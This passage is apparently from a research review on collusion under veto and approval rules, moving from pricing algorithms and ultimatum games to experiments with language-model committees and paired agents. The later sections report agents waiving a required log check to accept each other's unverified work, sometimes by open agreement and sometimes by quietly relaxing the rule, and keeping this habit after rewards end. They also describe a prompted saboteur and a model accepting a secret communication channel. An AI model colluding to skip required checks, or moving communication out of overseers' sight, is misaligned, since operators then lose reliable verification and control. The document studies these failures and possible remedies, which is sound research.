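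Without governance, half of the runs ended in severe collusion. With enforced sanctions, 5 of 90 runs (5.6 per cent) did, and the average tier fell from 3.1 to 1.8. The written ban did not reliably improve results. However, the tier is based on who supplies what, not on what customers pay. Both the tier and the sanctions depend on market results, so the firms may partly have learned to avoid what the program detects.

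The fines in Riemer and colleagues' experiment had much less effect, probably because they were small. Collusion accounted for about 18 per cent of the sellers' profits, while the fines generally took only a few per cent. Idowu and colleagues describe a study of Q-learning platforms by Chica et al. (2024) in which collusion fell sharply as the penalty increased and almost disappeared when it was large.

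Sanctions might work even better in a veto committee, because they need to deter only one member. In the committee of A, B and C, A gains only 0.25 per round from mutual approval. If A's expected fines for approving harmful proposals exceed that gain, A will stop, however patient it is. B and C gain four or five times as much from the arrangement, but they cannot continue it without A's vote.

Harmful approvals are much harder to detect than collusion in a market. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues could compare output with what competing firms would produce, but a record of yes votes provides no such benchmark. Fines for harmful approvals could also make members veto everything, since a veto never breaks the rule. A firm that stops colluding starts to compete, which helps its customers, but a committee that vetoes every proposal is useless, so a designer would have to fine unjustified vetoes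 too.

Idowu and colleagues sort the methods people use against collusion into five kinds. The last column of the table applies each kind to a veto committee.

| Method | Example among people | Possible use in a veto committee |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | The European Commission fined truck makers €2.93 billion in 2016 | Fine members for harmful approvals |
| Leniency and whistleblowing | MAN revealed the truck cartel and avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion | Spare the first member that reports a trade |
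| Monitoring and auditing | Regulators screen bids in electricity markets | Compare votes with independent estimates of payoffs |
| Market design | Sealed bids let a cartel member undercut the others unseen | Hide who cast a veto |
| Governance | Agencies rotate their staff | Replace members between rounds |

Leniency seems promising because it rewards a member for ending an arrangement it could already end with a veto, and it gives the overseer evidence that the votes don't provide. Hiding who cast a veto is less effective than a sealed bid, because the other members could still punish everyone by returning to sincere voting.

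Some of these methods are also harder to apply to AI agents. Idowu and colleagues point out that a developer can escape a sanction by making tiny changes to an agent and redeploying it as new. It may also be impossible to tell which agent or training episode produced the collusion. A unanimity rule makes responsibility a little clearer, since every member could have stopped a proposal that passed.

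### Learning with a real approval threshold

Few studies let learning agents decide under a rule that requires a certain number of approvals. The most relevant ones use the multiplayer ultimatum game, which Santos, Santos and colleagues proposed in 2015. A proposer keeps 1 − p of one unit and offers p to the rest of the group, the responders, who share it equally. Each responder accepts if p is at least its own threshold q. If at least M responders accept, the division goes ahead, and otherwise everyone gets nothing. When M equals the number of responders, each of them has a veto.

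For perfectly rational players in a one-shot game, M makes no difference, because responders accept any offer. *Learning to be Fair in Multiplayer Ultimatum Games* (Santos, Santos and colleagues, 2016) simulated 50 learning agents that became more likely to repeat a strategy the more it had earned them, but M did affect the offers these agents made. Stricter approval rules led to higher offers. Increasing the group size raised offers further under a strict rule and lowered them under a lenient one. Under a lenient rule, proposers in large groups could exploit responders because enough of them would nearly always accept a low offer.

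A simple calculation shows why. Suppose four responders have not learned anything yet, so their thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If all four must accept, an offer of p passes with probability p⁴, and the proposer expects (1 − p)p⁴. Its best offer is 0.8, which leaves the proposer and each responder with 0.2. If one acceptance is enough, the proposer expects (1 − p)(1 − (1 − p)⁴), and its best offer is 0.33. It keeps 0.67, and each responder gets about 0.08.

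Responders have reason to lower their thresholds as they learn, but this pressure is weak in a large group. Each responder gets only a small part of the offer, so it loses little when a proposal fails. If acceptance must be unanimous, a responder's threshold makes no difference when someone else refuses. Santos and colleagues found that average thresholds rose towards 0.5 as groups grew.

People respond to the rule in the same direction. In *Evolution of Collective Fairness in Hybrid Populations of Humans and Agents* (Santos, Pacheco and colleagues, 2019), online participants in groups of five or ten stated what they would offer and the least they would accept. They made fairer offers when every responder had to accept than when one acceptance was enough. The study collected 100 pairs of answers for each combination of group size and rule.

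Santos, Pacheco and colleagues also modelled a population in which agents copy successful strategies. Adding a few agents that always make high offers and reject low ones helped fairness survive even under lenient rules. Such agents have much more influence when they hold vetoes. Suppose a proposer faces nine responders, chosen at random, and can offer either 0.5, which always passes, or 0.1. If all nine must accept, the low offer earns the proposer less on average than the high one once about 6 per cent of the population rejects it. If one acceptance is enough, that happens only once about 91 per cent reject it. *Evolution of collective fairness in complex networks through degree-based role assignment* (2021) notes that responders who lack a veto can punish an unfair offer only if enough of them join in.

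Recent research on learning and fairness has mostly used simpler games. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) describes Q-learning studies of the ultimatum game with one proposer and one responder, some of which place the agents on a grid. Agents generally make fairer divisions when they give more weight to past experience and future rewards. *Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework* (2026) adds fairness to the agents' goals but still has only one responder, so it cannot compare approval rules.

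The multiplayer studies show that vetoes can protect responders from a greedy proposer even when nobody plans ahead. They provide little evidence about whether responders would learn to trade those vetoes. In the 2016 simulations, each game had a new random group, so responders had no lasting partners who could repay a favour. The games also had only one kind of proposal and no outsider who could lose from what the group approved.

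## Language models bargaining under a veto

The simple learners in the multiplayer ultimatum game had to find out by trial and error which offers would pass, but a language model can read the voting rule and the payoffs before it makes its first proposal. How well it uses this information seems to depend on whether it is voting or proposing.

### One offer and three votes

Fuad Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, tested committees of three in which one model played every member. Each member represented a group and had instructions to get the best payoff for it. One member, the proposer, chose a single plan, and all three then cast binding votes on it. If the plan failed, each group received its fallback.

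In the first experiment, GPT-4.1 played 18 games, each with eight possible plans, once under majority rule and once under unanimity. In 12 of the games the groups' interests conflicted, and exactly one plan was a compromise that left all three better off than the fallback. The proposer made an opening offer, the other two members replied with counteroffers, and the proposer then chose the final offer. Ali ran this last stage twice per game, once showing only the plans that members had named and once also showing their messages. The conflict games therefore produced 24 final offers under each rule.

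Majority rule passed 15 of the 24 plans, and all 15 left a group worse off than its fallback. Unanimity passed two, and both helped everyone. If the 15 harmful plans had needed three yes votes, none would have passed on the same ballots. In the six games without a conflict, the best plan for everyone passed every time under both rules.

Requiring unanimity protected every group, but the committee ended up with the fallback in 22 of 24 cases. A plan that would have helped everyone was available each time. The two members who did not control the final offer never proposed that plan in their 24 counteroffers, and the proposer put it to the vote only twice. Choosing at random among the eight plans would have produced it about three times in 24. Reading the others' messages had no clear effect on how much the proposer conceded.

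Ali then asked GPT-4.1 for new final offers based on the recorded discussions, sometimes with an aid. The aid listed how many groups would gain from each plan, repeated the number of votes needed, and included an instruction to assume that members vote for plans they gain from and against plans they lose from. In the 12 conflict games under unanimity, the proposer chose the compromise once with the standard instructions and nine times with the aid. Nobody voted on these offers, but the difference suggests that GPT-4.1 had often failed to work out which plans could pass.

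### A compromise that never reached the vote

Two further experiments used four plans per game and Qwen3-Next-80B, an open model from Alibaba. Before the proposer chose, the member who would lose under the proposer's favourite plan publicly asked for a plan of its own choice. The table shows one of these games.

| Plan | Proposer | Second member | Third member | Total | Groups that gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
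| Requested by the second member | 51 | 58 | 60 | 169 | 3 |
| Offered by the proposer | 77 | 33 | 71 | 181 | 2 |
| Other compromise | 57 | 47 | 50 | 154 | 3 |
| Fallback | 41 | 42 | 42 | 125 | 0 |

The proposer ignored the request and offered the plan that gave its own group 77 points. The second member would have lost 9 points, so it voted no. The other two voted yes, but the veto meant that everyone received the fallback. The proposer got 41 points, when it could have had 51 by granting the request or 57 by offering the other compromise.

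The second member had asked for a deal that all three had reason to approve, but only the proposer could put it to a vote. Someone who read only the votes would wrongly conclude that the second member had prevented a deal.

The rejected plan has the highest total, and it would have passed under majority rule. The two winners would have gained 65 points between them and needed only 9 of those to compensate the loser, but the rules allowed no payments.

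Ali ran 60 of these games. In each, two copies of the proposer saw the same payoffs, request and reminder that the offer needed three yes votes, but only one also saw how many groups would gain from each plan. The copy with these counts reached an agreement that helped everyone in 31 games, and the copy without them did so in 6, a difference of 42 percentage points (conservative 95 per cent interval 19 to 59). In an earlier set of 60 games, the copy with the counts did so in 37 and the copy without them in 1, but only the copy with the counts had received the reminder about three votes.

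Even 31 out of 60 is a modest result, because two of the four plans helped everyone and a random choice would have proposed one of them half the time. A proposer that granted the request would have offered such a plan in all 60 games, because the member at risk asked for one every time. Ali also points out that a proposer could have succeeded by picking any plan marked with a three, without thinking about votes.

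Selfishness does not explain the failures. A selfish proposer that expected a veto would have offered the compromise that gave it more, which was worth 57 in the game above. But in 54 of the 60 games without the counts, the proposer offered a plan that hurt another member, and its own group got only the fallback each time.

### Why the vetoes worked so well

Across both sets of 60 games, members voted on 240 offers. They approved all 75 that helped everyone, and the member at risk vetoed all 165 that would have reduced its group's points. Every missed deal resulted from the proposer's choice.

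The voters had an easy task, though, because each saw its own payoff from the offer next to its fallback, and no later round gave it a reason to accept a loss. Ali had also selected the model with the perfect voting record partly for voting correctly in an earlier screening test. To take part, a model had to get at least 23 of 24 test decisions right and reject all six losing offers that its vote alone could stop. A smaller model scored 22 and was excluded.

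The same model filled all three roles. Each game had a single final offer, so members could not repay a favour, punish a refusal or learn from the last failed proposal. If the game were repeated, they might start to approve the plans they vetoed here.

Suppose the game in the table came up in every round and the members took random turns in the three roles. The plan with 77, 33 and 71 would then give each an average of 60.3 per round, compared with 56.3 from the requested plan. If a veto meant that the committee used the requested plan from then on, a member would accept its 9-point loss when

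4δ ≥ 9(1 − δ), or δ ≥ 0.69.

Nobody has tested whether language models would find this trade.

### Ten rounds with a moving fallback

In *RoundTable*, Cho, Shu and colleagues (2024) gave groups more time. Three agents running OpenAI's GPT-4o mini divided three goods over ten rounds, and each agent had a different favourite. In every round they exchanged messages, proposed divisions and voted for one option. The options included the last division the group had adopted, which stayed in force if nothing else won enough votes, so the fallback changed whenever the group adopted a new division.

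| After ten rounds | Unanimity | Majority |
|---|---|---|
| Total utility, as a share of the maximum | 48% | 80% |
| Utility of the worst-off agent relative to the best-off | 88% | 64% |
| Rounds in which the group kept the old division | 93% | 71% |

More rounds helped the groups under unanimity, whose total rose from 34 per cent of the maximum in the third round to 48 per cent in the tenth. They still changed the division less than once in ten rounds on average. Their agreements were more equal but slower, like those of human committees under the same rule.

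Part of the deadlock probably comes from the voting format. Each agent could vote for only one option and all three had to pick the same one, so a vote could fail even when every agent would have accepted the same division. Poor proposals were another obstacle. Under unanimity, only 35 per cent of proposals gave the proposer more than it already had.

### Negotiations with two veto holders

Committees that give only some members a veto create more opportunities for exploitation. In *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (2023), Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues built negotiation games in which six parties discuss a project such as an airport. A developer wants to build it, and another party funds it. The rest include parties that would benefit, campaigners who want restrictions, and opponents. A deal settles five issues. Each party has secret scores for the options and a minimum total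 that it will accept.

A deal succeeds if it meets the minimums of at least five parties, including the developer and the funder, who therefore each hold a veto. After 24 turns of discussion, the developer names the final deal. A program checks it against the parties' minimums, so the parties do not vote on it. If the deal fails, a party usually receives a fallback equal to its own minimum.

Abdelnabi and colleagues told most agents to compromise. In some games, they told one or more greedy agents to maximise their own score while still seeking an agreement. In others, they told one hostile agent to sabotage the talks and gave it a fallback worth more than any deal. Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*, repeated these tests with two other models. The table shows how often the final deal succeeded.

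| Behaviour | GPT-4 (original study) | GPT-4o mini | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All compromise | 81% | 55% | 85% |
| Greedy developer, with a veto | 27% | 45% | 50% |
| One greedy campaigner, without a veto | 57% | 80% | 95% |
| Two greedy beneficiaries, without vetoes | 65% | 95% | 75% |
| All greedy | 26% | 50% | 15% |
| Hostile agent that chooses its own target | 63% | 90% | 85% |
| Hostile agent with an assigned target | 58% | 70% | 85% |

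A greedy developer made agreement less likely with all three models. Greedy or hostile parties without a veto also made it less likely with GPT-4, but the newer results do not show this pattern. Each of the newer figures comes from 20 games, so a rise from 55 to 80 per cent is five more successes and could be chance. The fall from 85 to 50 per cent with Qwen2.5-72B, from 17 successes to 10, is less likely to be chance.

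Carrasco Pollo and colleagues suggest that a greedy developer can block agreements until it secures a favourable share. But the developer writes the final deal itself, so it has nothing to veto at that point. If the deal fails, the developer most likely asked for more than the others' minimums allowed. Ali's proposers made the same mistake, and here it leaves the developer with its fallback.

Comparisons between models are less reliable than comparisons within a column. Mistral-Small succeeded in 80 per cent of the base games but in none of the games in another set, where GPT-4 had succeeded in 86 per cent. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues also found that the original scoring code accepted deals up to 10 points below the developer's minimum, which may have inflated success rates and made the developer's veto weaker than the rules implied.

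Newer reasoning models are much better at finding deals. Two models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs succeeded in 90 and 95 per cent of base games, and 65 and 55 per cent of their final deals satisfied all six parties, compared with 33 per cent of GPT-4's. These results show better cooperation, but the games included no greedy or hostile agents and so didn't test whether the models are better at resisting them.

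### Twenty games with a hidden saboteur

Each of those negotiations was separate, so no agent could recognise a party that had obstructed an earlier one. Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, adapted the games so that the same five agents met 20 times over different projects. Each game lasted up to 15 rounds. In each round, one agent proposed a deal and the other four voted on it. The proposer counted as a yes, and the game ended when a deal received four of the five votes.

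This rule required four of the five agents to accept a deal, so no agent held a veto. But one agent was a saboteur that posed as an ordinary party and preferred every game to end without a deal. With the saboteur present, the rule came close to requiring unanimity among the four honest agents, because if the saboteur always votes no, any one of them can block another's proposal. Every game had between 7 and 10 possible deals that met the minimums of all four honest agents.

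Some honest agents were pragmatic deal-makers. Others were hard bargainers, told to reject deals that only just beat their fallback and to settle only on strong evidence that the others had no more to give. After each game, the agents gave each other trust scores between 0 and 1. These scores were all they carried into the next game. Some groups also received advice on how to use them.

Sarker and colleagues tested six model settings and concentrated on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, both with reasoning switched on. The reasoning versions of DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.4-Mini reached agreement in about 95 per cent of games even without trust scores, which left little room for improvement. Without reasoning, models often accepted deals worse than their fallback. At least one agent did so in 46 per cent of Grok's agreements and 68 per cent of GPT-5.4-Mini's. A veto would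 give these agents little protection. Ali's voters, who saw the offer and the fallback explicitly compared, never made this mistake.

### When distrust blocked good offers

With trust scores, agents accepted 15 to 28 per cent of the saboteur's offers and 48 to 60 per cent of the honest agents' offers. These figures cover only offers that met the voter's own minimum, so any agent that rejected one was holding out for more.

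Voters had good reason to distrust the saboteur, but that reason had little bearing on the value of its offers. A deal became final as soon as it passed, and each voter knew exactly what the deal was worth to it. The saboteur's motives mattered only for guessing whether a better offer would come. Yet voters with little trust in a proposer often doubted offers better than their fallback, and some treated them as lures. The advice encouraged this by telling agents to doubt the motive behind a deal from a party with a low score.

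Agents could also distrust the wrong agent. When Gemini agents scored each other using a fixed list of behaviours, only 27 to 30 per cent of their low-trust votes were about the saboteur's proposals. Most of the rest were about proposals from honest agents that bargained hard.

The most damaging refusals were of offers from honest agents. In games with two hard bargainers, a deal that all four honest agents could accept often failed because one hard bargainer and the saboteur both voted against it. This happened in about 90 per cent of the failed Gemini games with trust scores and in up to 48 per cent of Grok's. The hard bargainer had usually identified the saboteur, but it recognised in only 0.8 per cent of these cases that its own vote was decisive because the saboteur was certain to vote no.

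The next table shows the share of games that ended in agreement. Agents formed the scores in the second and third rows using their own criteria.

| Condition | Gemini, two hard bargainers | Gemini, one | Grok, two hard bargainers | Grok, one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trust scores | 47% | 37% | 42% | 46% |
| Scores without advice | 47% | 49% | 47% | 45% |
| Scores with advice | 47% | 53% | 54% | 69% |
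| Random scores with advice | 47% | 34% | 47% | 56% |

Trust scores alone never raised agreement significantly. When Sarker and colleagues added advice to the scores that Grok agents had formed without it, agreement in games with one hard bargainer rose by 17 to 31 points. The agents had already learned whom to distrust but needed advice to act on it. Gemini's agents identified the saboteur at least as well, but agreement among them rose much less because their hard bargainers usually held out regardless of whom they trusted.

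### Votes that agents return

Trust can help a group work around an obstructive member, but vote trading also requires agents to repay support. *NomicLaw* (Hota and Jokinen, 2025) measured how often agents do so. Agents drafted laws for dilemmas about AI over five rounds. In each round, every agent proposed a rule and voted for one, which could be its own. A winning rule earned its author 10 points, and everyone could see earlier votes.

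In groups of ten different open models, agents returned a vote to someone who had supported them in the previous round 16 per cent of the time. In groups of five copies of one model, they did so 45 per cent of the time. The difference overstates any tendency of copies to favour each other, because an agent voting at random would return a vote 10 per cent of the time in a group of ten and 20 per cent in a group of five.

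The copies also voted for themselves more often. Copies of Llama 2 did so in 87 per cent of rounds. Self-voting would raise the measure further if it counts a repeated vote for oneself as a returned vote. Hota and Jokinen ran each model only once per dilemma in the groups of copies and treat those results as descriptive.

Alliances did not last in either kind of group. Agents joined or left the winning side in 39 per cent of rounds in the mixed groups and 36 per cent among copies. No agent could block a rule or had a stake in its content, so agents gave up much less by returning a vote than they would by waiving a veto. The study shows that language models sometimes repay votes without being told to, but not that they would accept a real loss in return for a later favour.

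### Whether blocking paid

Sarker and colleagues' hard bargainers came closest to using refusals as threats. They rejected most of the acceptable offers they received, and under the voting instructions, anyone who rejected a deal was supposed to say publicly what would have to change. If these refusals had worked as threats, groups that refused more often should have reached better deals when they did agree.

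The averages show no sign of that. In the games with two hard bargainers and no trust scores, honest agents gained about 18 points over their fallback per agreement with Gemini, 19 with Grok and 18 with DeepSeek. Yet DeepSeek's groups agreed in 95 per cent of games, while Gemini's and Grok's each agreed in fewer than half. The gains are averaged over all four honest agents, so the hard bargainers may still have taken a larger share than the deal-makers, but they would have needed a much larger one to make up for the failed games.

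A similar calculation applies to Abdelnabi and colleagues' greedy developer. With GPT-4, greed cut the success rate from 81 to 27 per cent, so the developer had to gain three times as much over its fallback in each successful deal to break even. With Qwen2.5-72B it needed 1.7 times as much, and with GPT-4o mini 1.2 times. Greed could therefore have left the developer better off with the weaker negotiators, but a higher score in successful deals does not alone show that it did.

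Greedy agents without a veto had more success. Abdelnabi and colleagues found that the final deal could over-reward a greedy agent at the expense of the developer and other parties. In the repeat study, a greedy environmental group finished about 13 points above the average party with GPT-4o mini and 25 points above with Qwen2.5-72B. The other parties had little chance to resist because their instructions were to compromise. Under a cooperative prompt printed in *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (2025), it is "very important" that everyone reach an agreement, as long as the agent's minimum score is met. An agent with that instruction is easy to hold near its minimum, even without a veto threat.

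The clearest resistance came from Sarker and colleagues' proposers, which learned to do without the saboteur's vote. Without trust scores, at most 13 per cent of the proposals examined aimed for a deal that could pass without that vote, compared with 41 to 52 per cent when proposers had both scores and advice. This defence works because a deal needs only four of the five votes. Under unanimity, agents could not get a deal past a saboteur even when they had correctly identified it.

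A member might also veto to get better terms rather than to cause deadlock, and Ali's game shows how this could arise under repetition. Suppose the roles stay fixed and the proposer has learned to offer the compromise that pays 57, 47 and 50. The second member would prefer its own request, which pays it 58. It loses 5 points in each round it vetoes, and would gain 11 per round once the proposer gave in. With δ = 0.9, it would profit from vetoing for up to 11 rounds if the proposer then gave in for good. The proposer loses 10 points in each round of deadlock, and keeping the compromise is worth only 6 points per round to it, so it would benefit from holding out for at most 4 rounds.

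The second member therefore has the stronger threat, although the proposer controls what comes to a vote. If the second member won, the result would be hard bargaining rather than exploitation, since the proposer would still receive 51, more than its fallback of 41. A test would need the same members to play many rounds in fixed roles, with binding votes and a record of past refusals. None of these experiments met all these conditions.

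## When two language models must both approve

Ali's voters never approved a plan that hurt them, but they voted on a single final offer and did not interact again. Two agents that check each other's work over many episodes can form habits. In the tasks described here, each agent must reject the other's work unless it has seen certain evidence, and the pair colludes when both agents waive that rule.

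### A rule that no pair can satisfy

Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026) built such a task for *Emergent collusion in long-horizon LLM agent interaction*. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) uses the same task to ask whether collusion survives once it has formed. Two agents, Alice and Bob, play up to 13 episodes with full memory of earlier ones.

In each episode, each agent tests a short program against its specification and records whether the program has a bug. The agents then send each other two messages of up to 200 characters, and each accepts or rejects the other's work. The rule allows an agent to accept only after reading the other's complete log of tool calls. These logs are 2,000 to 24,000 characters long, which is too long for the messages, so an agent that follows the rule has to reject every time.

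The reward favours accepting. An agent earns 10 points if its verdict on its partner's work is right, and another 10 if its partner's verdict on its own work is right. If both agents did their tasks correctly, each gets 20 points when both accept, 10 when only one accepts, and nothing when both reject. As long as the partner's work is more likely right than wrong, accepting it raises both agents' expected reward, whatever the partner does.

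This makes collusion much easier than vote trading, because Alice and Bob lose nothing by accepting and don't need the threat of deadlock to keep colluding. Only an operator who wanted them to check the logs is worse off.

In the game, a rejection doesn't block any joint decision. But if an operator used the pair's work only when both agents had accepted, either agent could veto it by rejecting.

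### How pairs started to accept

According to Cahyono, Shi and colleagues found collusion in 94 per cent of trajectories (whole series of episodes) across 10 models. Some pairs openly agreed in their messages to accept each other's work. In others, an agent privately relaxed the rule and decided that a summary was good enough.

Cahyono tested OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, pairing each with a copy of itself. Cahyono counted collusion as formed once both agents had accepted in two episodes, and saved 15 histories per model at that point, 45 in all. Reaching that point took an average of about six episodes for GPT-6-Luna, three for DeepSeek and seven for Gemini.

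Only 9 of the 45 histories began with an open agreement, 5 of them with Gemini and 4 with DeepSeek. In one, a Gemini agent proposed that they accept "if our conclusions seem reasonable". An overseer who searched the messages for such agreements would have missed the other 36 histories.

The reward was necessary to start the collusion. Another 15 pairs per model played 10 episodes without any reward, and in those 450 episodes the two agents never both accepted.

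### After the reward ended

Cahyono then resumed the saved histories under different conditions, in 1,325 runs including the controls. The main comparisons start from the same histories, so differences between conditions do not come from how the collusion formed. The table shows how often both agents accepted in the next three to five episodes.

| Change after collusion had formed | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
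|---|---|---|---|
| Reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops without notice | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops and agents are told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| 10-point penalty, unexplained | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| 10-point penalty with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops, past messages deleted | 0% | 100% | 45% |
| Reward stops, reasons for verdicts deleted | 26% | 99% | 100% |
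| Reward stops, private reflections deleted | 66% | 100% | 90% |
| Reward stops, all memory deleted | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Telling the agents that the reward had ended made little difference to DeepSeek and Gemini. GPT-6-Luna's rate fell, but in only 8 of its 15 histories, so the drop could be chance. Also deleting the instruction to maximise reward left that rate at 59 per cent. One Gemini agent reasoned that a pragmatic approach had worked in the past, wrote that it was "torn" now that the reward was gone, and then accepted. Pairs that had begun with an open agreement did not revoke it.

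An incentive may matter more before the habit forms. In Zeng and Rudzicz's experiments, GPT-4.1 accepted every offer of a secret hint when its instructions told it to maximise points, but only 14 per cent when they did not. Even then, it accepted every offer of a secret communication channel. These experiments used different models and tasks, so the comparison is loose.

The unexplained penalty had no significant effect, possibly because it was too small. An agent lost 10 points each time it accepted without the complete log. This cancelled the agent's own gain from a correct acceptance, but its partner still gained 10 points. If both accepted correct work, each got 20 − 10 = 10 points, compared with nothing if both rejected, so the pair still had a reason to exchange favours. Only a penalty above 20 points would have removed that reason, and Cahyono did not test one that large.

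The audit message told an agent that it had broken the rule and why. It reduced collusion in all 15 GPT-6-Luna histories, although the size of the penalty had not changed. Most DeepSeek and Gemini pairs kept colluding, so an operator cannot rely on a warning without testing it on the model being used.

The task also matters. In a small pilot with just five histories, GPT-6-Luna agents answered questions by searching a database instead of checking programs. Both agents still accepted in 12 of 25 episodes when the reward ended without an announcement, but in only 1 of 25 when the end was announced.

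### A new partner's veto

With the reward stopped, Cahyono deleted one agent's memory and left the other's full history intact. The agents without memory rejected their partner's work all 294 times. The remaining colluder still accepted unverified work in 73 per cent of its verdicts with GPT-6-Luna, 99 per cent with DeepSeek and 56 per cent with Gemini.

Joint collusion therefore stopped at once. If the pair's work had needed both approvals, one new member would have enforced the rule without knowing what the pair had done before. An operator who looked only at joint outcomes would think the problem was solved, but the old member would collude again as soon as it had a willing partner.

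Newcomers always rejected in their first episode, but when the reward continued, many learned to accept, much as the original pair had. The next table shows how often collusion formed again within five episodes, with figures in brackets for pairs of the same two models in which both agents were new.

| Remaining colluder | GPT-6-Luna newcomer | DeepSeek newcomer | Gemini newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|
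| GPT-6-Luna | 50% (13%) | 80% (33%) | 40% (7%) |
| DeepSeek | 93% (60%) | 100% (100%) | 100% (80%) |
| Gemini | 47% (13%) | 100% (60%) | 87% (27%) |

Collusion usually returned even when the newcomer was another company's model. Across the six mixed pairings, it returned in 69 of 90 runs, whereas it formed in 38 of 90 when both agents were fresh. The choice of newcomer still matters, since GPT-6-Luna resisted collusion longer beside a DeepSeek or Gemini colluder than another copy of the colluder's model did.

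Collusion returned faster with a colluder and a newcomer than with two fresh agents, mainly because only one agent still had to learn to accept, and the colluder did not have to persuade it. With GPT-6-Luna in both seats, the colluder accepted 75 per cent of the time and the newcomer 40 per cent. If they had chosen independently, both would have accepted in 30 per cent of episodes, close to the actual 33 per cent. Fresh agents each accepted 31 per cent of the time, so both would have accepted in 10 per cent of episodes by chance, and they did so in 12 per cent.

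Gemini pairs accepted together in 49 per cent of episodes, compared with the 40 per cent expected by chance. Gemini newcomers paired with a colluder also accepted more than twice as often as fresh Gemini agents paired with each other, so the colluder probably influenced the newcomers.

Cahyono's colluders kept colluding when they were paired with new partners. Changing partners has a different effect on the simple pricing algorithms discussed earlier, because a Q-learner's habits fit the partner it trained with. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) matched trained sellers with partners from other training runs, and coordination fell by 80 per cent.

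Replacing members of a veto committee one at a time is therefore a weak remedy as long as the incentive remains. An operator could replace a member after every episode so that one is always new, but under this rule the new member would reject everything, including good work.

### What the agents had to remember

Collusion depended on different parts of memory in different models. GPT-6-Luna relied on the shared messages and on the reasons recorded with each verdict. DeepSeek kept colluding after losing any one part of its memory. Deleting the messages cut Gemini's collusion to 22 per cent in pairs that had started by private relaxation, but left it at 96 per cent in pairs that had openly agreed. Cahyono suggests that the agents in the latter pairs had restated their agreement elsewhere, for example in their reasons.

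The agents' private reflections mattered least to the collusion, although Shi and colleagues look there for signs that an agent has relaxed the rule. Deleting only these reflections is therefore unlikely to stop it.

GPT-6-Luna seemed to keep colluding only while it remembered being rewarded. Cahyono took five of its histories, stopped the reward and let each agent remember only its latest episodes. With a memory of two episodes, collusion ended immediately. With a memory of five, both agents accepted in 24 per cent of the next five episodes and in none of the five after that, once the rewarded episodes had dropped out of memory. When agents kept their full memory, both accepted in 72 per cent of episodes throughout. This suggests that a rolling memory limit would eventually end collusion after the reward stops, although five histories from one model are limited evidence.

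Longer memory can make agents less cooperative. In *How memory can affect collective and cooperative behaviors* (2026), agents running Gemini 2.0 Flash played a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours. Those with assigned personalities cooperated less as their memory grew, until most defected. Memory lets agents keep what they have learned from each other, which in this game was mostly distrust.

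### Collusion or a learned belief

Cahyono concludes that a colluding agent has learned to treat a summary as enough evidence, regardless of its partner. This differs from a pact, in which each agent accepts because it expects the other to.

Several results support this reading for GPT-6-Luna. When Cahyono told the remaining agent that its partner was new and remembered none of the earlier episodes, it still accepted 73 per cent of the time, the same rate as without the notice, although an agent that was returning favours would have had good reason to reconsider. None of its 146 stated reasons mentioned the replacement.

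GPT-6-Luna agents also showed little loyalty to their partners. In one test, an auditor asked each agent whether its partner had sent the complete log, and the partner lost 10 points if the agent honestly answered "no". Colluders had accepted 50 of 60 pieces of work in those episodes, but they answered the auditor truthfully all 60 times. In another test, Bob admitted that his answer might be wrong and asked Alice to accept it in return for an earlier favour. Colluding agents accepted wrong work in only 2 of 27 such cases.

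Simple repetition does not explain the results. Cahyono cut off the histories at a point before collusion began, when the agents had mostly rejected, and changed the rule to allow summaries. The agents then accepted in 88 of their first 90 verdicts. They kept accepting out of habit after the reward ended, even though they could drop a habit of rejecting as soon as a new rule allowed it.

Private belief does not explain all the results. Nine pairs made an agreement, which is collusion in the ordinary sense. After the reward stopped, GPT-6-Luna and Gemini colluders also accepted less often with a newcomer than with their old partner, and Gemini's rate fell from 100 to 56 per cent. The newcomer's messages may have reminded them of the rule, or their willingness may have depended partly on the partner.

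*Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) makes a similar distinction for social norms. A norm exists only if members of a group act alike, expect others to do the same and believe that they ought to. Cahyono measured mostly behaviour, so it is unclear whether the agents held such expectations about each other.

The answer also depends on the definition of collusion. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021) notes that some definitions require firms to know they will be punished for deviating. Alice and Bob would not meet that requirement, because accepting already benefits each of them and neither threatens the other.

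Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found a similar lack of punishment among Q-learning sellers. When one seller cut its price, its partner did too, which looked like retaliation. But in 960 of 1,024 pairs, the partner also cut its price after a price increase. On average, a seller could have raised its profit by 17.5 per cent by responding to its partner in the best possible way. Prices stayed high because neither seller tried the deviations that would have been profitable. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso argue that this weakens the case for legally treating such a pair like a cartel, although customers pay too much either way.

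Under Foxabbott and colleagues' definition, the pair colludes only if someone else loses. The operator has no payoff in this game. It might gain from the agents' conduct if their summaries are accurate, because agents that reject everything provide no useful check. The harm depends on how much faulty work the agents approve.

The main limit of the experiment is that nobody could satisfy the rule. Starting to accept summaries was therefore arguably a sensible adaptation, and Cahyono treats only its persistence as the problem. The results may not carry over to a rule that is inconvenient but possible to follow. Cahyono also selected pairs that had started to collude within 10 rewarded episodes, and these may be more likely to keep colluding than pairs that started later.

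After Cahyono repaired the channel so that complete logs could get through, colluding agents rarely accepted Bob's work, which was now deliberately faulty. They accepted it in none of 45 cases with GPT-6-Luna, none of 45 with DeepSeek and 2 of 45 with Gemini. Agents without any memory never accepted it. The repair did not require a monitor to catch an offence first. But Alice received the log in this test, so the result does not show whether she would have insisted on one if Bob had failed to send it.

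The designer of a veto committee should check that members can meet the conditions for approval. If they cannot, members must either block everything or learn to ignore the rule, and they may keep ignoring it even after the conditions can be met.

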